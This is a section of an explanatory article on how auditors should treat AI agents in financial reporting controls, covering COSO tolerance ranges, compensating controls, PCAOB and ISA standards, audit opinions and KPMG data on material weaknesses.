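### Should "control failure" mean something else for an agent?

COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change because generative AI gives probable rather than certain answers. It expects companies to set tolerance ranges for measures such as task accuracy, data leakage, bias, how well people can explain the output, and how fast the model changes.

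Auditors already accept some deviations when clerks perform controls. Ranges can also reveal a gradual decline that a yearly pass-or-fail test would miss. In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains its forecasting model, or restores the old one, when forecasts fall outside the tolerance for two periods in a row. Waiting two periods suits slow drift but not sudden faults. If the company in the invoice case had waited two months before acting on the faulty update, the agent would have misdated 800 invoices, worth $4 million.

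COSO does not say who should set the ranges. Management is the obvious candidate because it is responsible for the control, but it also wants the agent to pass. The people who run the agent could propose a range and someone outside their team could approve it. The auditor needs a separate limit based on materiality, which for the two kinds of mistake in the invoice case is:

share the agent misses + share the clerks release × (1 − share the agent misses) ≤ 600 ÷ 2,400

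If the clerks wrongly release 20% of the defective invoices they receive, the agent may miss at most 6.25%. If they release 10%, it may miss up to 16.7%. The agent's limit therefore depends on the clerks, and a company that cuts their review time has to hold the agent to a lower miss rate. The 6.25% and 16.7% limits are upper bounds, because the rest of the accounts will contain errors too.

The calculation also makes it harder for management to adjust the range to fit the results. Suppose the company's limit is 5%, the agent misses 8%, and management proposes to raise the limit to 8%. With clerks who release 20%, that three-point change raises the possible error from $2.88 million to about $3.2 million. COSO warns of "threshold creep" in the settings that let an agent post transactions on its own. As with those settings, companies could require several people to approve each change to a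 tolerance, and keep the old limit, the new limit and the reason on file for the auditor.

An auditor can't judge how severe an error is from a tolerance range, even an honestly chosen one. The faulty update left 96% of the quarter's invoices in the right period, which would satisfy an accuracy tolerance of 95%. Good results on bias or data leakage would not offset the $6 million. Under AS 2201, severity depends on what misstatement could reach the accounts, so there can be a material weakness even when an agent stays within all its ranges. An agent can also fall outside a range without seriously putting the accounts at risk.

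### Other ways to cover the risk

When a control fails, the PCAOB's *AS 2301* gives the auditor of the financial statements two options. The auditor can test other controls over the same assertion, or assess control risk as higher and change the planned direct tests.

Another control, called a compensating control, may also reduce the severity of the deficiency. The PCAOB requires it to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. Suppose a finance manager compares each quarter's purchases with the budget and investigates differences above 5%. The quarter's invoices total $150 million, so the manager would ignore anything below $7.5 million, including the missing $6 million. The threshold would have to be below 2% to catch $3 million, and the budget would have to be accurate enough for differences that small to be meaningful.

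A better check is for a clerk to list every delivery up to 31 December for which the company recorded no invoice that year. The list would include the deliveries for all 1,200 missing invoices, as long as the clerk takes the dates from the warehouse, not the agent. The auditor can test this check in January, since controls over the year-end close normally run after the year has ended.

One of COSO's cases shows that such a check can catch an error but may catch it late. A system estimated a company's unbilled expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. Staff caught the omission in their month-end comparison of actual and expected figures, but the close took longer and the company had to make an adjustment the following month. The company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and a controller's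 review of the system's logic at each close.

The company can also take the decision away from the agent. A fixed program could set the accounting period from the warehouse's delivery date, whatever date the agent reads on the invoice. If the program goes live in November, before year-end the auditor can test it with a few cases and test the ITGCs that protect it. The program would not correct the invoices the agent misdated in October, so staff would still have to move those to the correct period.

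Sometimes the agent passes its tests but an IT general control (ITGC) fails, for example because 15 former employees could still edit the agent's prompt. The FRC's edition of ISA 330 suggests finding out whether anyone exploited the weakness, for example by inspecting access logs that those users could not alter. It also accepts other controls that address the same risk, such as a reconciliation to a bank statement or to a separate system that the weakness does not affect.

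If no other control is good enough, the auditor sets control risk at the maximum and tests the figures directly. For the dating fault, a program could compare the delivery date with the accounting period on every invoice recorded between October and March. Direct tests can support a clean opinion on the financial statements but not on ICFR, because they don't show whether the company would have found the error itself.

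### When direct tests are not enough

Auditors can't always replace tests of controls with direct tests. AS 2301 requires auditors to test controls when direct tests alone cannot provide enough evidence about an assertion. This may happen when a company creates, processes and stores important information only in electronic form. ISA 330 has a similar rule, and the FRC's edition gives the example of a business that keeps no documentation of its transactions outside its IT system.

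Even when a supplier's invoice is a PDF, the auditor can usually ask the supplier for another copy and look at the goods or a signed delivery note. Suppose instead that the company uses an agent to buy online advertising. The agent places the orders, records how often each advertisement appeared and approves the bills. There are no goods to inspect, and the only evidence of what the company received is in the agent's own records. If the agent counted every appearance twice, an auditor could compare 1,000 bills with those records and find that they all agreed.

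A larger sample would not help, because every item would come from the same unreliable source. The auditor has to test the controls over the accuracy and completeness of the records, such as a fixed program that imports the counts and a daily comparison with the advertising platform's figures. If those controls fail too, the auditor can ask the platform for its own counts, and direct tests may then be enough with that outside evidence.

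If the auditor cannot get such evidence, ISA 330 requires either a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for a stated matter, or a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion. Companies should therefore think about outside evidence before they let an agent both carry out transactions and keep the only record of them.

### What happens to the auditor's opinions

In the United States, the same fault can lead to different opinions on the financial statements and on ICFR. The table shows the likely results for the dating fault if nothing else is wrong.

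| What happens | Financial statements | ICFR at 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| The company repairs the agent in November, corrects the accounts, and the repaired agent passes its tests | Favourable | Favourable |
| The fault is still there at year-end, but the clerk's check of deliveries finds all the missing invoices | Favourable | Favourable if the check is precise and reliable enough |
| The fault is still there, the auditor finds the $6 million, and the company corrects it | Favourable | Adverse, if the company's controls would have missed it |
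| The company refuses to correct the $6 million | Qualified or adverse | Adverse |
| The company prevents the auditor from testing the agent or any other control that matters | Favourable only if direct tests provide enough evidence | No opinion, or the auditor withdraws |

If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the company's controls would not have detected, the PCAOB treats it as an indicator of a material weakness. The auditor also has to ask whether careful officials could still trust the company's records, despite the deficiency, by the standards they would use for their own business. A company that can't say how often its agent is wrong might have trouble with that test even before anyone finds a misstatement.

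The auditor must report every material weakness in writing to management and the audit committee, the board members who oversee financial reporting. The auditor must also report lesser deficiencies to management in writing. In an adverse report on ICFR, the auditor identifies the material weakness and states whether it affected the opinion on the financial statements. If management left the weakness out of its own assessment, the auditor must say so and describe the weakness and its actual and potential effects.

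### Failures that companies have disclosed

Material weaknesses are fairly common, but it is hard to tell from public disclosures how many involve AI. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) found them in 238 of 3,307 annual reports (7%) from companies with year-ends up to June 2025. The five main themes were missing documentation, too little accounting expertise, IT and access problems, poor separation of duties or control design, and inadequate disclosure controls.

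KPMG had no separate category for AI and attributes none of the weaknesses to an AI agent. This is weak evidence that agents caused no material weaknesses, because a failed agent could appear under several of the five themes. The share of these companies with IT problems rose from 31% in 2021 to 58% in 2025, which KPMG partly attributes to the growing number of systems that matter to financial reporting. A lack of accounting staff or expertise affected 73%, up from 59% a year earlier. KPMG expects heavier use of AI to increase the need for people who understand IT controls.

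In one disclosure in the study, a company reported a material weakness in the automated controls over tools that brought in and converted data from outside processors. It then had to treat other automated controls, and the manual controls that used the data, as ineffective too. The company did not say whether the tools used AI, but an agent that extracts data could cause a similar problem. If an invoice agent misread quantities, for example, every later check that used its figures would also fail.

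The KPMG study covers a period before most of today's agents were in use, and it does not cover enforcement cases. In a more recent survey, described in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026), 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. The figure covers AI errors in general, so some may have had nothing to do with the accounts.
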